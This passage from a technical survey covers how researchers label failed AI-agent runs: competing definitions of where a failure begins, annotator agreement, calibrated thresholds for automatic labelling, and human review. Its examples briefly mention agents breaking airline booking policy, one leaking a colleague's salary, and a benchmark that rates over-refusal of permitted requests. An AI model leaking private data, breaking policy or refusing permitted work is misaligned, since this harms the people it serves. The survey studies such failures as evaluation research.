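which means that correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes meet this condition, the label goes to the earliest. With C(τ) as the set of decisive mistakes, the labelled agent and step are

(i′, t′) = the pair (i, t) in C(τ) with the smallest t.

Nobody restarts the agents from the corrected step t, so annotators have to imagine how the run would have continued, and the label depends on what they imagine. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later steps "accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes every later step right, so correcting any mistake leads to success as long as the task was still achievable. The decisive error is then the first mistake in the run, even if it was trivial and the agent fixed it a moment later.

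An annotator could instead assume that the agents would repeat their later, unrelated mistakes. A correction then counts only if nothing else would have ruined the run. Under this assumption, a run with two independent fatal mistakes has no decisive error, because the run would still fail if only one were fixed.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) use the same formula but tell annotators to skip mistakes that the agent later corrected or that never affected the outcome. In one of their runs, an agent was changing an airline booking. At step 9 it ignored the user's requested flight times, but it found a suitable flight a turn later. At step 25 it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy requires the same cabin class throughout a reservation. The agent spent most of the remaining steps on failed payments, then transferred the customer to a person.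 The annotators chose step 25, although the formula taken literally would select step 9 or an earlier one.

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers, without relying on an imagined run. Their annotators find this failure by working backwards from the end of the record.

Wang and colleagues, who found the crashed runs in Who&When, use a different starting point in their November 2026 study. Their "origin" is the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. This fault can lie in an agent, a tool, an outside system or the task description.

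OpenClawBench has fields for three onsets. The earliest recoverable onset is the first step where going back or intervening could plausibly prevent the failure. The earliest harmful onset is where harmful behaviour begins, and the earliest state-contamination onset is where wrong information enters the agent's memory or stored state. Liu and colleagues describe the recoverable step as the onset in their guidelines, but the labels they release mark the harmful one. Anyone who uses these labels to decide where to roll an agent back may therefore choose too late a step.

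Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, give up on a single step. They studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that work through a command line, and marked three points in each:

- the decisive error, which determines the eventual failure but need not be the first error in the run;
- lock-in, after which the record shows no successful recovery;
- the first observable sign that something is wrong.

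In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, where it wrote every page. The first sign of the problem came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

Across all the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first sign at about step 16. Within a run, the median time to recover between the error and lock-in was only one step, even though the overall medians are about five steps apart. The error and lock-in fell on the same step in 39% of runs, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Lock-in describes what the agent did, so a recovery may still have been possible afterwards. In the website example, the agent could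 presumably still have moved the finished pages into the repository at step 23.

### A ten-step example

In this invented run, a user asks an office assistant to check that the staff list is from this month, then order name badges for everyone on it.

1. The agent looks for the list in a folder whose name it has misspelt, and finds nothing.
2. It corrects the spelling and finds the list.
3. It opens the list, but the file tool returns an outdated copy.
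4. It writes in its plan that the list is ready to use, without checking the date.
5. It saves the names to its memory file.
6. It compares the prices of two suppliers.
7. It places an order with the saved names.
8. It pays, after which the supplier accepts no changes.
9. It tries to activate the badges, and the building's entry system rejects three names as former staff.
10. It reports that the badges are on their way.

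The order includes three people who have left, so the task fails. The definitions place the start of the failure, or another key moment in it, at seven different steps.

| Step | Definition | Used by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decisive error, formula taken literally | Zhang and colleagues | With the right spelling and no later mistakes, the order would be correct. |
| 3 | Origin | Wang and colleagues | The outdated copy is the earliest fault that reaches the order. |
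| 4 | Decisive error, without repaired mistakes | Qi and colleagues | The agent skipped a check that would have saved the run. |
| 5 | Earliest state contamination | Liu and colleagues | The wrong names enter the agent's memory. |
| 7 | Earliest harmful step | Liu and colleagues | The wrong names leave the agent's own files. |
| 8 | Lock-in | Zhao and colleagues | The agent can no longer change the order. |
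| 9 | First observable sign | Zhao and colleagues | Nothing before this reports a problem. |

The earliest recoverable onset would also be step 4. The first failure without recovery would be step 4 too, unless the annotator counts the tool's fault at step 3 as a failure.

Each answer is useful to someone. The maintainer of the file tool needs to know about step 3, and a developer who wants the agent to follow instructions needs to know about step 4. A company that wants a person to approve purchases should place the approval before step 8. A monitor that reacts only to error messages about the list could not react before step 9.

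### Different definitions

Nobody disputes the facts of the badge run, so reading it more carefully would not bring the seven answers closer together. Much of the disagreement in published labels appears to be of this kind.

Wang and colleagues compared their origins with the human-labelled decisive steps in 88 Who&When runs. A language model had chosen the origins without using the human labels. The origin matched the decisive step in 40 runs, was earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and was later in 11. The two were at most one step apart in 52 runs, which included 66% of the short algorithm-generated runs and 45% of the long hand-crafted ones.

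The origin was usually earlier because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and an agent acted on it only later, at the decisive step. Wang and colleagues consider these cases consistent with the human labels, since the origin and the decisive step are defined differently. This is only partly convincing, because if correcting the plan would also have saved the run, the earliest-step rule should have put the Who&When label on the plan. Some of the 37 labels are therefore probably too late under Who&When's own definition. In other cases, the annotator may not have regarded an untested assumption as a mistake, or the fault may not have been an agent's.

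The annotators may also have judged mistakes by severity, and the most severe mistake is often not the earliest. Zhang and colleagues write that when several agents made mistakes, people had to select the most severe ones, and that severity can be subjective.

In most of the 11 runs with a later origin, the labelled step was an error, but the agents repaired it and a different fault caused the failure. Wang and colleagues checked all 11 by hand and call these real disagreements. But the literal reading of the formula counts repaired mistakes, so it would produce labels like these.

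Barke and colleagues describe the same pattern in a run where Who&When labels step 3 as the error because the web-browsing agent could not open some documents. The orchestrator then switched to the file-reading agent, and the run became unrecoverable only later, after an agent invented a file path. The researchers relabelled 44 of the hand-crafted Who&When runs under their own definition and chose the same step as the original label in 16.

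An automatic judge that always named the step chosen by Barke and colleagues would score 36% on those 44 runs if the Who&When labels were the reference. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested twelve models on Who&When. On hand-crafted runs, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, named the labelled step 39% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 36% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs are not identical, but a judge could evidently understand a run well and still score in this range.

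Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out the labelled step. On the algorithm-generated runs, the small model Qwen 7B identified the right step at most 14% of the time when prompted, while a probe on its activations found it 48% of the time. They conclude that models' activations often encode the right step even when their answers don't give it. However, the probe had the advantage of training on labelled runs, so it may have learned which of several plausible steps the Who&When annotators tended to choose, information the prompted model didn't have.

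### Different readings of the same record

Annotators still disagree when they all work from one definition. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, three annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step before discussing their answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (read like Cohen's kappa), was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. The Who&When annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels.

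The first wrong step is hard to locate partly because a failed run can contain many errors. Qi and colleagues took 50 failed runs from existing benchmarks and had three people mark every local error. Counting only the errors that all three marked, they found 381, or almost eight per run. Of these, 50 were labelled as critical, one for each run. The agents later repaired 205 of the others, 22 had no further effect, and 104 persisted to the end. Each run therefore had, on average, about two other persistent errors that could be mistaken for the critical one.

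Under several of the definitions, the onset of a failure depends on whether the agent repaired an error. That is a question of fact, but people find it hard to answer consistently. Their agreement on what became of each error was only 0.378 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on whether a step was an error in the first place was higher, at 0.538.

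For their own benchmark of 486 failed runs, Qi and colleagues again used three annotators per run and accepted a step if at least two chose it. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 91% of the time on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps. Agreement was lower on programming runs, which averaged 120 steps. The team annotated 110 of these and dropped 24 because no two annotators had chosen the same step.

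The reported pairwise agreement for the remaining 86 runs is 66.7%. Each of those runs has at least two matching answers, so all three annotators must have agreed on 43 runs and only two on the other 43. Including the 24 dropped runs lowers pairwise agreement to 52%, with all three annotators agreeing on 39% of runs. Even these figures may be too high, because all the annotators saw the same suggestions from three language models before they decided. A review tier would have kept the 24 dropped runs, but the released benchmark omits them, so it doesn't test how a judge handles them.

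OpenClawBench reports much closer agreement. In an audit of 140 runs, separate from the 300 described earlier, two people labelled both the type of failure and its onset. The silver onset was within one step of the human consensus in 97 of 103 cases (94%).

This result provides little evidence about difficult runs because of how Liu and colleagues selected the cases. All 140 came from the released pool of high-confidence labels. The 103 are those that both the model and the human consensus labeled anomalous, which excludes 25 runs that both labeled normal and 12 that only the model flagged. A tolerance of one step is also easy to meet when runs are short. In a run of five steps, always answering "step 3" is within one step of the correct answer for three of the five possible onsets.

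The consensus is also only partly a joint decision, because Liu and colleagues used the first annotator's onset outside the adjudicated cases. Using the second annotator's onset instead changes the number of matches only from 97 to 96.

All 37 silver onsets matched for the two failure types that involve writing too early or under ambiguity, compared with 60 of 66 for the other three types. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because a write is a visible event in the log, whereas an agent may come to rely on weak evidence gradually rather than at a particular step.

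### Runs with no single answer

Some failures have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the badge order also went to the wrong office. Correcting step 4 would fix the names and correcting the address would fix the delivery, but the run would still fail unless both were corrected. Even a reviewer who fully understood this run could not accurately fill in a form that allows only one onset step.

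Wang and colleagues recorded that 34 of 95 failed runs had a second, independent fault that also led to the failure. Reruns might show that some of these second faults were harmless, but even if half were, about one failed run in six would still have two causes.

In other runs, the failure builds up over many steps. An agent with a limited number of steps may spend them on small detours, none of which would have mattered alone. Wang and colleagues noted this kind of exhaustion in 18 of the 95 runs. An agent may also repair an error but need more than half of the run to do so. Qi and colleagues' tool keeps such an error as a possible cause, because the lost steps may have prevented the agent from finishing.

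### Ways to record an uncertain start

The earliest-step rule takes little effort to apply and gives every run a label. It works when labellers agree on which steps were mistakes and only need a way to choose among them, but not when they disagree about whether an early step was a mistake. When a run has two causes of failure, the rule labels only the first, so the task may unexpectedly fail again after a developer fixes that step.

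Scoring a judge with a tolerance of a few steps keeps the original label but accepts nearby answers. Zhang and colleagues proposed such a measure alongside exact accuracy. It is sensible when the ambiguity is between planning a wrong action and carrying it out, since these often fall on neighbouring steps, but it does not help when two possible causes are at opposite ends of a run.

*AgentRx* shows both the use and the limits of accepting answers within a few steps of the label. On runs from a retail customer-service benchmark, the tool's accuracy rose from 54% for the exact step to 84% within five steps, so many of its misses were close. On the 44 long Who&When runs, it rose only from 32% to 51%, and the average answer was more than 25 steps from the label. On a third set of runs, from cloud-service incidents, accuracy reached 100% within three steps, but those runs have only two to six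 steps, with a median of three, so almost any answer would have counted. A tolerance should depend on the length of the run, or at least be reported with it.

**A span** marks the whole stretch in which the process was going wrong, such as steps 4 to 8 of the badge run. Liu and colleagues suggest scoring a predicted span by dividing the number of steps it shares with the reference span by the number of steps in either span. A prediction of steps 3 to 7 would share four steps out of six and score 0.67. Spans suit failures that build up gradually, but they are less suitable for failures with separate causes because they include the harmless steps in between, such as the price comparison at step 6.

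When a failure has separate causes, a set of steps is a better format. For example, In and colleagues let their experts mark several steps per run, and they ask judges to do the same and give a rationale for each step. A set takes more work to annotate and score, but it keeps the information that the other formats discard.

Leaving the onset empty records that the run failed, and usually how, without specifying the first wrong step. Sending the whole case to review also withholds the failure label until someone resolves the case, which is excessive if only the onset is in doubt. Everyone can see that the badge order was wrong, so sending that run to review would remove a certain failure from the labelled data because of a dispute over whether it began at step 3 or step 4.

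### The empty-onset rule in OpenClawBench

OpenClawBench uses both of the last two treatments. If the only problem with an annotation is that the evidence does not support its onset, the pipeline clears that field, keeps the rest and accepts the run as "repaired". If the annotation has other problems too, the pipeline sends the run to review.

The rule follows from Liu and colleagues' requirement that automatic repairs involve no judgement about what the run means. The pipeline can delete an unsupported onset, because this only removes a claim, but choosing a different onset would require judgement. Under the guidelines, an empty onset is therefore better than a precise one without support. The verdict that the run was anomalous can remain if separate evidence supports it.

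This reasoning fails when something else is wrong, because the labels depend on one another. When a run contains two faults, OpenClawBench assigns the type that fits the earlier one, so an annotator who cannot say which fault came first cannot be sure of the type either. If the rationale describes one fault and the marked span covers another, the missing onset may mean that the annotation mixes up two failures. Clearing the field would make the record look tidy but would not resolve the contradiction.

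The same dependence is a weakness of the rule, because a run's type can be uncertain even when the consistency check flags only the onset. It would be safer to clear the onset automatically only if every plausible onset leads to the same type. In the badge run, for example, a reviewer would want to know whether moving the onset from step 4 to step 7 changes the failure type from weak evidence to a premature external write.

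The guidelines are somewhat inconsistent about the rule. Their table of repairs clears an unsupported onset, but the accompanying text sends an ambiguous one to review. These instructions are compatible if "unsupported" means nothing in the record backs the chosen step and "ambiguous" means the record backs several. Liu and colleagues do not draw this distinction explicitly, so two people applying the guidelines could treat the same run differently.

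The repaired tier contains 514 runs, including some with other small defects such as missing fields. That is 1.6% of the corpus, but most runs are normal and have no onset to find. This repair could have affected at most about one in six of the roughly 3,000 anomalous runs. Anyone who measures how well a detector locates failures should report how many runs had an empty onset, because those runs count towards detecting failures but not towards locating them.

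## Deciding which cases to withhold from automatic labelling

Nobody can check every label in a corpus of thousands of runs. A pipeline therefore needs a signal that a label is doubtful and a rule for how doubtful a label must be before it goes to human review. The rule is easier to design than the signal, and rules of this kind were in use long before language models.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and a review costs d. If the most likely label has probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so assigning it costs 1 − p on average. Review is cheaper when

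d < 1 − p, or equivalently p < 1 − d.

If a wrong label does five times as much harm as a review, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. Suppose a model assigns the invented run with the locked spreadsheet probabilities of 0.55 for "weak evidence", 0.35 for "ignored error" and 0.10 for "normal". Choosing the most likely type would do, on average, 0.45 times the harm of a wrong label, compared with 0.2 times for a review, so the type should go to review.

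However, the two failure types together have a probability of 0.90, so accepting "some failure" has an expected loss of only 0.10, half that of a review. The scheme can therefore record that the run failed and withhold only the type. If a person is going to read the run to determine its type anyway, checking the verdict adds almost no work, so it makes sense to treat the verdict as provisional until then.

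*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may decline to answer, describes a similar partial rejection for models that assign several labels to one case. The empty onset in OpenClawBench applies the same idea to another field.

PRM800K, an older dataset that OpenAI released in 2023, contains human ratings of about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Raters could mark a step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that was still technically valid, and users of the data could decide later whether to count these steps as good or bad. The neutral label records the rater's doubt but doesn't send the step for further review.

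Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer always finds the right answer. If reviewers err with probability r, the expected loss from a review is d + r and the threshold drops to 1 − d − r. If d is 0.2 and r is 0.1, the pipeline should accept any label with a probability of at least 0.7. In the paired records that Zhu and Pu made identical, a reviewer can only guess between two origins, so r is 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.7 from a review and 0.5 from an immediate guess. Leaving such a case unresolved avoids a review that cannot help.

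The rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. In practice, confidence scores are nearly always estimates, and Hendrickx and colleagues advise against using the rule with estimated scores. They recommend choosing the threshold based on the model's performance on labelled cases.

### Coverage against error

The error rate that belongs with coverage counts only the cases that receive a label. If a judge labels m of n cases and gets w of them wrong, then

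coverage = m / n and error = w / m.

A stricter threshold for automatic labelling usually lowers both the share of cases labelled and the error rate among them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured this for language models that predicted which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. A prediction counted as an error if it differed from the human preference.

| Target agreement with humans | Coverage | Error among labelled cases | Withheld, per 1,000 cases | Wrong labels, per 1,000 cases |
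|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22.2% | 0 | 222 |
| 80% | 77.6% | 19.8% | 224 | 154 |
| 85% | 60.9% | 14.8% | 391 | 90 |

Compared with labelling everything, the 85% target withholds 391 cases and avoids 132 wrong labels, so it gives up about two correct labels for each wrong one it avoids. In Chow's terms, this is worthwhile if a review costs less than about a third as much as a wrong label. The comparison is approximate because GPT-4 judged every case in the first row, while cheaper models judged some in the other two rows.

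An error rate is easy to misread without the coverage (the share of cases labelled), since a judge can achieve a low error rate by labelling only the easiest cases. According to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), a common solution is an error-reject curve, which plots the error rate against the share of withheld cases.

### Behaviour outside the label set

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to withhold a label. **Ambiguity rejection** applies when similar cases have different correct labels. More training examples do not help if the record lacks the information needed to tell these cases apart. **Novelty rejection** applies when a case is unlike anything in the training data.

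A confidence threshold can catch ambiguous trajectories and still miss ones that fit none of the labels. In an earlier example, the assistant saved the right total but mentioned a colleague's salary in its reply. A model that must divide its probability among the five OpenClawBench types and "normal" might give "normal" 0.95, because the assistant ignored no error and wrote nothing too early. That label clears a threshold of 0.8 but is wrong. Probabilities over a closed label set only compare the labels with one another, so they don't measure how well the best one fits.

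According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a model that has only learned to tell labels apart supports ambiguity rejection, but novelty rejection requires a model of what ordinary cases look like. That model can be a filter that compares each run with the training data before labelling. Another approach is to train a separate model for each label and treat a run as novel if it fits none of them and ambiguous if it fits two.

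A novelty filter will flag many harmless runs. An agent that solves a task in an unfamiliar way may look as unusual as one that leaks someone's salary, and a newly released model may make half the corpus look unusual. A language model judge can also have an extra option, such as "a fault that fits no type", but this only helps if the judge detects the fault.

OpenClawBench refers failures outside its five types to review, and its consistency checks can reject a type that the evidence does not support. But if a judge assigns an odd case to the nearest type and gives a plausible rationale, the label may still pass. The list also has at least one known gap. Liu and colleagues wrote guidelines for eight types but dropped three, including state contamination, which covers risky writes to the agent's memory on weak or uncertain grounds. Some runs with state contamination will fit a remaining type,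 but others probably won't.

### Stated confidence

The easiest way to detect doubt is to ask the judge how sure it is. Jung and colleagues found that this worked poorly with 2024 models. On one chatbot benchmark, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority in 72% of cases, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 21 percentage points on average. When a correct verdict was compared with a wrong one, the correct verdict had the higher stated confidence only 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

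For agent runs, newer models give more useful scores. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason about a run and then state the probability that the agent had completed its task. On web tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a successful run a higher probability than a failed one 93% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 91% of the time. On tool-use dialogues, the figures were 79% and 85%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.55, because they measure how well the scores separate successful runs from failed ones rather than correct verdicts from wrong ones.

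Asking the same model repeatedly and counting its votes worked less well. With ten answers per web run, Claude Sonnet 5's figure fell from 91% to 69%. Ten votes allow only eleven scores, and a model that usually repeats its answer will give most runs the highest or lowest score.

An overconfident judge can still be useful if it ranks the cases correctly, because a threshold set on labelled data will be higher to compensate. Gan and colleagues prove that, under their method, rescaling a judge's scores without changing their order cannot improve the result, since the same cases end up on each side of the threshold. A judge that ranks cases poorly therefore needs to be replaced or retrained.

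### Disagreement among judges

Another option is to ask several judges and withhold the cases on which they disagree. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this to build training data for locating failures. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read 1,496 failed runs and named the step that caused the failure. The judges that returned a valid answer were unanimous on 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346 (23%). The remaining 384 (26%) went to manual review.

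The failed runs averaged 26 steps, so if three judges had chosen steps at random, at least two would have picked the same step in only about 11% of runs. The actual figure was 74%. The judges were evidently responding to something in the runs, but the same thing could have misled them.

Shared errors make a panel of judges look more reliable while making its verdicts worse. Suppose three judges decide whether a run failed, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 52% of runs, and only 1.5% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. Now suppose all three misjudge the same 10% of runs, and their errors on the remaining runs are independent and just frequent enough to keep each judge at 80% overall. They then agree on 73% of runs, but 14% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong.

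Judges can share errors because they learned from similar text, follow the same prompt or read the same truncated record. In *ReCast*, all three judges received the entire run in a single prompt. Jin and colleagues tested this kind of prompt on Who&When with three other models, which identified the human-labelled step in 22% to 27% of the algorithm-generated runs and 3% to 18% of the hand-crafted ones. The models that did the labelling may be better at finding the step, and some of the mismatches come from disagreement about where a failure starts. But the scores are low enough to justify checking the 1,112 labels that rest on agreement between judges. Jin and colleagues report no human check of these labels.

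The labels have some value, because a classifier trained on them found the human-labelled step in 45% of the algorithm-generated runs, more than any other method in the comparison. Sending reviewers a random sample of the unanimous cases along with the disputed ones would be a sensible precaution.

A single model can also produce useful disagreement. Jung and colleagues gave their judge a few example decisions from each of five human annotators in turn, then measured how consistent its answers were. With GPT-4-turbo, this method scored 0.72, compared with 0.55 for stated confidence. People also found the withheld cases harder. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer in those cases, compared with 90% in the accepted ones. Agreement was still high enough that human review could have settled many of the withheld cases.

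### Failed consistency checks

A consistency check compares the parts of a finished label with one another and with the record. OpenClawBench checks whether the type is on the list, the required fields are present, the marked span is valid, the onset fits the type, and the rationale is based on evidence in the run. An "ignored error" label on a run without any errors should fail, however confident the model was. Software can run the more mechanical checks on a whole corpus with little effort.

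Such checks catch incoherent labels but can miss wrong labels that are coherent. OpenClawBench's table of review conditions lists an unreadable or truncated record, missing fields, a malformed span, a contradiction in the type, and an unsupported onset combined with other problems. A label can meet none of these conditions and still be one that a careful reader would dispute. The guidelines tell the annotating model to refer a run when two types are equally plausible, but this works only if the model identifies both.

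This may be why the review tier contains only 2.8% of the corpus. When two people labelled 300 runs from the released data, they disagreed about the verdict or the type in 26 (8.7%), even though the released labels had also passed a filter on the model's confidence. That filter seems to have withheld far more runs than the review tier did. Before the filter, the pipeline had accepted 30,398 runs. The release contains 26,503, almost 3,900 fewer, compared with 866 in review.

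### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold is easier to trust if someone has tested it on cases with known answers. Jung and colleagues use such a test to guarantee a maximum error rate. The user chooses that rate, α, and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, δ.

1. Collect a calibration set of human-labelled cases (500 in the main experiments), and have the judge give each one a verdict and a confidence score.
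2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count the cases above it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still compatible with this count, at confidence level 1 − δ.
4. If this upper bound is no more than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Otherwise, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

With λ as the chosen threshold, the result is that

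P(judge agrees with human | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

and this holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set.

The upper bound in step 3 protects against lucky samples. If ten cases lie above the threshold and the judge got all ten right, the observed error is zero. But a judge that is wrong 10% of the time would still get all ten right 35% of the time. The chance of such a judge making no errors falls below 5% only when the sample has at least 29 cases.

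Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 random splits of a chatbot dataset, with a target of 85% agreement and δ at 0.1. It met the target in 91% of the splits and labelled 63% of the cases on average. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed error, without the upper bound, met the target in only 54% of splits. Setting the threshold at 0.85, as if the confidence score were a true probability, met it in 0.1%. This is Chow's rule with d at 0.15, so its failure shows how much the rule depends on correct probabilities.

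The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on replies from one group of chatbots and testing on replies from another, and the target still held in more than 90% of splits. The guarantee also treats human labels as the truth, and this dataset had only one per case. If people disagree about what an anomaly is, a judge can satisfy the guarantee by matching one person's view.

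The guarantee also applies to the labelled cases as a group. A judge that is wrong about 10% of them overall could be wrong about nearly every run with a rare type of failure. Anyone who needs reliable labels for each type has to calibrate separately for each one, which takes many more human labels.

### Several runs of the same task

Agent data usually violate the independence condition, because researchers run many agents on the same tasks. If a booking form is hard to use, five attempts at it will probably fail together. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information is left:

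effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of runs, m the number per task and ρ the correlation between outcomes on the same task. One of Gan and colleagues' test sets has 520 runs of agents working at a command line, but only 13 tasks. With about 40 runs per task and a correlation of 0.43, the 520 runs are worth roughly 30 independent ones.

Ignoring this can produce false guarantees. On a set of simple web tasks, the usual calculation allowed automatic labelling of 98% of runs with an error limit of 20%. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the error exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the resamples, above the guaranteed maximum of 5%. The 98% coverage is also less impressive because the limit was loose. Only 16% of the runs were successes, so a judge that called every run a failure without reading it would have met the limit, with an error rate of 16%.

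TaskBoot resamples whole tasks instead of single runs. It draws as many tasks as the calibration data contain, with repeats allowed, and computes the error among the runs that the judge would label. It repeats this many times and accepts a threshold only if the error stays within the limit in almost all draws. The method is an approximation that improves with more tasks, and it doesn't guarantee that the error will stay within the limit for small samples. In simulations with 20 or more tasks, the error exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials.

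The table gives the share of runs that three judges could label as failures under this method, with an error limit of 10%.

| Judge | Web tasks | Tool-use dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 0% |
| Small model trained for the purpose | 58.5% | 29.7% |

The small model has 4 billion parameters and costs about a hundredth as much per decision as GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks kept out of calibration, its actual error was about 3% to 4% for web runs and 1% for tool use. If a review takes six minutes, as Gan and colleagues assume, the model would save about 59 hours of reading per 1,000 web runs. All these figures come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

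These guarantees cover only failure labels, where an error means discarding a run that succeeded. At a practical error limit, the judges rarely qualified to pass runs automatically. People would therefore still have to read most of the apparent successes, some of which may have reached a correct result through a faulty process.

Gan and colleagues found that two numbers predict most of the variation in coverage across their seven test sets. With π as the share of successful runs and A as the probability that an untrained judge scores a success above a failure, their fitted formula is

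coverage ≈ 1.08 (1 − π)(2A − 1) − 0.05.

For the tool-use dialogues, π is 0.48 and A is 0.80, which gives about 29%. Seven test sets are limited evidence for a general law, but a team can measure both numbers on a few hundred labelled runs before spending anything on training.

On one set of code-repair runs, A was only 0.53 and coverage was zero for every judge. A hidden test suite determines whether each repair works, but its results never appear in the record, so the judge is nearly guessing and no threshold can separate its correct labels from its wrong ones.

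Labels that meet the error limit can still make an unbalanced dataset. Gan and colleagues retrained their judge on runs it had been allowed to label automatically. At most 4.1% of those labels were wrong in any of six rounds, yet a second round on the web runs reduced coverage from 58.5% to 46.5%. They attribute the drop to how the runs were selected, because the new training labels were all failures of the kind the judge already recognised.

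### More evidence before review

When the judge lacks evidence, the pipeline can search for more before sending the case to a person. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested this on factual questions. The judge first assesses an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web and tries again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains. With an error limit of 20%, a 14-billion-parameter judge accepted about 45% of its verdicts on one set of trivia questions without searching.

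Badshah and colleagues prove their error bound for a fixed pair of thresholds. Searching through many pairs for the best one weakens the guarantee, so they also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. The experiments exclude the abstentions, which are nominally for human review, so the results don't show how many a person could have resolved.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) offers a similar choice to agents that are still running. It calibrates a risk threshold on completed runs, and an agent whose risk exceeds the threshold can abstain, retrieve information again, call a safer tool or hand the case to a person. For finished runs, the extra evidence would come from the full log instead of a web search.

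## How human reviewers resolve a case

When neither software nor a model judge can determine how to label a run, a person has to read it. The label then depends partly on what that person sees and which answers the form allows.

### From trigger to decision

Asif and colleagues, who test whether users can talk office assistants into breaking company policy, send a run to a person if at least one of these conditions holds:

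- The model judges assign materially different outcomes.
- A judge's confidence falls below a set threshold.
- Software has established what the agent changed, but not whether its refusal or completion was justified.
- Something went wrong during execution, and its bearing on the outcome is unclear.
- The evidence supports more than one plausible reading.

The reviewer receives a short packet instead of the whole run. It contains the user's objective, the relevant policy, the disputed turns with their tool calls and outputs, and the state of the environment before and after. It also includes the results of the software checks, the label and confidence from each of two model judges, and a summary of why the judges disagree.

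In an invented case, company policy requires a manager's approval to send a confidential report outside the company, and a manager has approved sending it to "the auditors". The user asks the agent to send it to a consultant who works with the auditors, and the agent refuses. Software can confirm that an approval exists and that no file left the company, but it can't determine whether the approval covers the consultant. One judge labels the refusal correct, and the other labels it an over-refusal.

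Most of the review form is easy to fill in for this case. The tools worked, the agent broke no policy, and it refused. The reviewer may answer "unresolved" to the question of whether the refusal was justified, and the form also allows that answer for whether the agent violated policy. But the overall decision must be one of the benchmark's five outcomes, and none of them means "unresolved". "Indeterminate" would be wrong because nothing broke. The reviewer must therefore choose between correct refusal and over-refusal, and can express doubt only by marking low confidence and adding a note.

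Anyone who reads only the outcome will miss that doubt. A better rule would leave the outcome open whenever the sub-question that decides it is unresolved.

The packet saves reading time, but a short excerpt is risky in this benchmark because an action's safety can depend on something that happened many turns earlier. If the manager narrowed the approval at turn 3 and the packet covers turns 11 to 13, the reviewer will learn of the change only if the software included it in the description of the environment. Reviewers should at least be able to open the full run.

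Asif and colleagues compared partial versions of their procedure with the final labels to see what each source of evidence contributes. Software checks alone missed 7% of unsafe completions and 14% of over-refusals, the kind of error at issue in the consultant example. Software and model judges together matched 96% of the final labels. Human review is the only remaining step, so it seems to have changed about 4% of the labels. Asif and colleagues do not report how many runs people reviewed, how many reviewers there were or how often they agreed. Without the number of runs reviewed, we can't tell whether reviewers overturned most of a small set of cases or a few in a large one.

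### Discussion, rules and a casting vote

Zhang and colleagues used discussion to label the 184 failed runs in Who&When. Three experts divided the runs among themselves, and each named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. They also marked each label as certain or open to some doubt, and each expert had doubts about 15% to 30% of their own labels. In a second round, all three discussed the doubtful labels until everyone was persuaded, rather than deciding by majority. In a third, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any discrepancies and relabelled where necessary.

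The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per run in total. Annotators spend much of their time checking facts outside the record. If an agent failed to find something on a website, for instance, they have to visit the site to see whether the information was there.

Under this procedure, labels get the most discussion when the annotator who assigned them was unsure. Confident mistakes are checked only in the third round, by a colleague who reviews the existing label instead of labeling the trajectory from scratch.

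For Gold-300, a sample of 300 OpenClawBench runs, Liu and colleagues instead had two of the paper's authors label every run independently, without seeing the model's labels. They had to choose "normal" or one of the five failure types, with no option for "unsure". The separate audit of 140 runs used the same method and also covered the onset.

| | Gold-300 | 140-run audit |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes settled | 26 (8.7% of runs) | 42 (30% of runs) |
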